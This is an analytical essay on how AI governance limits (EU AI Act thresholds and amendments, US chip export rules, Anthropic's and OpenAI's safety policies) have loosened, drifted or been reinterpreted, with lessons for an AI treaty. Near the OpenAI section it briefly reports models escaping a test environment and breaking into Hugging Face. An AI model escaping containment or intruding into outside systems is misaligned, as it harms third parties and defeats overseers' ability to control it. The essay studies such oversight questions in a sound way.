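Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. The FLOP count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving work to those stages.

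The 10^25 FLOP threshold is ten times MIRI's proposed limit, and crossing it leads to extra duties instead of a halt. The threshold has not changed, but it now covers more models because developers use more computation. In early 2023 only GPT-4 was above it, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. Meanwhile, better methods have let developers build more capable models just below the threshold.

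The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP unless Parliament or the member governments object, and the Act lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. Lobbyists can correctly argue for lowering the threshold because less computation now yields the same ability, or for raising it because 10^25 FLOP no longer singles out the most advanced models. The outcome will therefore probably depend on who is lobbying the Commission at the time.

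The Act did not make clear who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. The Commission decided in guidelines published in July 2025 that the modifier takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A company could therefore add almost 10^25 FLOP to a model that had taken 3 × 10^25 without taking on those duties. If each company measures its third against all the computation already used for the model it receives, four companies in a row could multiply the total by (4/3)^4, or about 3.2, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

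This resembles the chain of subsidiaries in the imaginary treaty, though the Commission had a sensible reason for its rule. A hospital that adapts a chatbot to its own records shouldn't have to do the safety work of the company that built it. Very few modifications came near the one-third threshold in 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

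### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU made its first large amendments to the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a bigger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, the delay is 16 months for high-risk uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines for high-risk systems.

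The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and higher-than-expected compliance costs as its reasons. More than 120 civil society groups had called the wider package of reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Under the European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the duties would have started some months after the Commission found the standards ready, with a final deadline in case it never did. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which leaves officials less discretion.

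A less conspicuous amendment narrows the term "safety component", which helps to determine whether a system is high-risk. Whether an AI system has a safety function now depends on its intended purpose "as determined by the provider". Systems that only assist users or improve performance don't count. The lawmakers argue that the old definition covered harmless software. But the new one gives providers a reason to call their products performance tools, since doing so may spare them a lot of work.

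The amendments also softened a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The original duty had applied since February 2025, although the online guide says the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

The EU also added two bans, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, which gave lawmakers a scandal with identifiable victims to respond to. Lawmakers might not get a similar prompt to strengthen a ban on general AI, since the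 first clear evidence that it was too weak could be a disaster.

An AI treaty could partly copy how the new bans are drafted. A company breaks them if it sells a system intended for making such material, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces the material and the company hasn't taken adequate precautions. A company therefore can't escape the bans by giving its product an innocent purpose. However, the lawmakers state that developers may still build the underlying ability to generate images, and they treat precautions as adequate if these match the state of the art and clearly reduce the likelihood of abuse. That is reasonable for image software, but the same approach to superintelligence would let a company build it with the best controls then available, even if those controls weren't good enough.

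### Chips designed to fit under a limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's development of military AI. The department scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. Exporters needed a licence for a chip if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes (GB) per second or more.

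Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially an A100 with slower links to other chips. It later did the same with its next generation of chips, producing the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 on 2,048 H800s.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Exports to China |
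|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Restricted from October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Restricted from April 2025, with licences from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Restricted, with licences possible from January 2026 |

In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also restricted some weaker chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area, because buyers could otherwise combine many of them. This limit began at a score of 1,600 for the densest chips and 2,400 for less dense ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 and isn't dense enough to fall under the 1,600 limit.

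The H20 does about a seventh as much arithmetic as the H800, but its memory is faster. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model, and in late 2024 developers began selling reasoning models that do much more of their computation while running. This made the H20 more useful than its score indicated, a case of drift. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it the very next day. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 in April 2025, under a new administration, this time based on memory and link speed.

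The new restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue. Officials argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Critics, including several former security officials, thought the chips would help China's armed forces and its AI companies. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's score. Under a rule issued in January 2026, officials consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory speeds below 6,500 GB per second. The conditions include tests in the United States and a cap tied to American sales.

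The Trump administration also cancelled a broader rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, calling it burdensome and damaging to relations with other countries. The outgoing Biden administration had issued the rule in January to limit chip exports to most countries and exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Designers quickly found what the score didn't measure, and the same could happen under an AI ban. Link speed and then memory gave them ways around the limits, as post-training and inference might under a limit on training. The department could respond without asking a legislature or another country, which made it easier to tighten the limits and later to loosen them. But these limits are meant to hold back a rival. A ban on general AI would also restrict governments' own companies and armed forces, so governments might have less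 interest in closing gaps.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a specified ability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

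Several small changes came before the large one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin. A model's ability to copy itself and survive online without help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. It now led only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said that frequent testing had crowded out better testing, and that the science was too immature to support a precise margin. The same revision also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

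On 14 May 2025 Anthropic dropped the requirement in its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it put the standard into effect for the first time. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft added little to the dangers the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but the timing made it look as if Anthropic had adjusted the standard to fit what it could already do.

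The way a company measures a threshold can also move it. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model did too well on most of the automatic tests for them to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic went back to the last five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent, and concluded that none of the 16 believed the threshold had been reached. It doesn't seem to have questioned the other 11 in the same way. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report that month didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

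Later that month Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

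*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but GovAI's first reaction was still rather negative. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

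The policy had always allowed for revisions, and from October 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Critics replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it wanted one, and that people had understood this one as unconditional. An employee who led the rewrite accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

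Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against competitors whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but hasn't promised to.

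### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research has also changed. From October 2024 it was a year in which effective compute grew about 1,000-fold, roughly twice the average pace of 2018 to 2024. It is now progress at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that would normally grow ninefold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

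In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace of progress doesn't meet its threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If good ideas became so scarce that progress would halve without AI, and AI kept it at its old rate, the threshold wouldn't be met even though AI was responsible for half of all progress. The company wants the threshold to identify the start of self-reinforcing growth, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

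On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), the company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had concluded in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model didn't meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two conclusions are compatible because the policy lets the company act on either an observed or an expected doubling. METR's assessment had pointed to a similar acceleration a few days earlier.

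Counting expected progress makes the threshold stricter, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it. But Zinner points out that outsiders can't check the forecasts. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

Anthropic openly repealed the obligation to stop in February, so it didn't have to stop when it reached the threshold in November. Under its 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves, and Anthropic couldn't have continued without it. Security at about that level is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and keep records of all critical AI development, which AI will search for threats. An outside expert must also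 review its risk reports.

### OpenAI's changing levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, originally graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. According to Fortune (2025), the company used to rule out releasing any model above medium risk. After the April 2025 revision, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

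That comparison exaggerates the change, because the levels no longer measure the same thing. The 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), "High" and "Critical" describe what a model can do before safeguards. Either version could have allowed the release of a model with dangerous abilities and very good safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks and a stronger standard for reducing them.

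The clause about rivals loosened the policy, although OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left the matter to its terms of service. Critics objected that a system able to persuade almost anybody of almost anything would be too dangerous to manage that way.

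OpenAI also set its highest threshold for AI research differently from Anthropic. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A company that had only doubled its pace of progress could have met Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of OpenAI's.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might meet the company's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was also dealing with a separate incident in which its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety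 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. With suitable tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

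Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It could satisfy this condition by writing the standard itself. Allowing development on these terms is planned relaxation if the safeguards are good enough, and the extra computing costs suggest that OpenAI took them seriously. But nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were good enough. A treaty that allowed general AI once "adequate safeguards" existed would have the same weakness if the developer decided what was adequate.

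Laws have begun to make such policies harder to ignore. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days, or risk a fine of up to $1 million. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document covering its legal duties in California and the EU. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements separately when they go beyond its own policy. Either company could therefore weaken some voluntary promises without changing the document that regulators enforce.

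### Open reversals and quieter changes

| Change | Route | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act leaves out national security and research (2021–24) | Exemption | Looser |
| Police exceptions for facial recognition return (2023) | Exemption | Looser than Parliament's text, stricter than the Commission's |
| Parliament adds bans to the AI Act (2023) | Open amendment | Stricter |
| 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed | Drift | More models covered, but abler models below it |
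| One-third rule for modified models (2025) | Reinterpretation | Unclear, since no earlier rule existed |
| EU delays high-risk duties (2026) | Open repeal for a limited time | Looser |
| EU changes "safety component" and the training duty (2026) | Redefinition | Looser |
| EU adds two bans and strengthens the AI Office (2026) | Open amendment | Stricter |
| US drops the link-speed condition (2023) | Redefinition | Stricter |
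| The H20's fast memory becomes more valuable (2024–25) | Drift | Looser |
| US restricts the H20 (2025) | Redefinition | Stricter |
| US cancels the worldwide chip rule (2025) | Open repeal | Looser |
| US licenses the H20 and H200 (2025–26) | Exemption | Looser |
| Anthropic relaxes its testing rules (2024) | Redefinition | Looser |
| Anthropic leaves insiders out of its security standard (2025) | Exemption | Looser |
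| Anthropic relies on a staff survey (2026) | Reinterpretation | Probably looser |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (2026) | Open repeal | Looser |
| Anthropic's trustees can demand outside reviews (2026) | Open amendment | Stricter |
| Anthropic excludes a steady pace from its research threshold (2026) | Redefinition | Looser |
| Anthropic counts expected progress (2026) | Applying the existing text | Stricter |
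| OpenAI redefines its risk levels (2025) | Redefinition | Mixed |
| OpenAI adds the clause about rivals (2025) | Exemption | Looser |
| OpenAI releases a Critical model with new safeguards (2026) | Planned relaxation | Looser |

Most of the important loosening was public. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the pause, and journalists reported the change within days, so it was an open reversal rather than hollowing out.

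The chip licences are the closest example of hollowing out. The 4,800 limit is still in the regulations, so someone who read only the threshold would think the restriction was intact, but the government can now license a chip that scores more than three times as much. However, the government used this exemption to reverse the restriction openly. The president announced the H200 decision himself, and the Commerce Department published the conditions.

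The number of changes to these limits doesn't predict how often a treaty would change, because these limits are easier to change. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, and needed only its board's approval after consulting a group of trustees. The Commerce Department can revise its chip limits on its own. Even the EU took only about eight months to pass the Omnibus. The main text of MIRI's treaty would be much harder to amend, so countries would probably repeal parts of a treaty like that less often. People who wanted to weaken it would have more reason to use exemptions and reinterpretations, so the record of these limits may understate how often they would do so.

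### Limits that moved just before they applied

Several of these limits changed shortly before they would have started to burden anyone. The United States cancelled its worldwide chip rule two days before companies had to comply, and the EU delayed its high-risk duties six days before they were due to apply. Anthropic excluded insiders eight days before its stricter security standard took effect, and dropped its promise to pause nine months before it met the research threshold.

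One explanation is that people don't fight a rule until they can see how it will burden them. But they also learn more as the date approaches. By 2026 European officials knew that the technical standards were late, which nobody could have been sure of when the Act passed.

Some limits did not move. Dozens of European companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act, but the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. The American chip export limits of 2022 took effect within days of being announced, which left little time to lobby against them.

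This suggests that a ban on general AI would be safer if it applied from the first day than if it took effect in stages or once AI reached some future level of ability. MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit would restrict companies immediately, so they would fight it during the negotiations, and some governments might refuse to sign. More governments would sign a limit far above the compute used for current models, but they would find out whether they were willing to obey it only when one of their companies was about to cross it.
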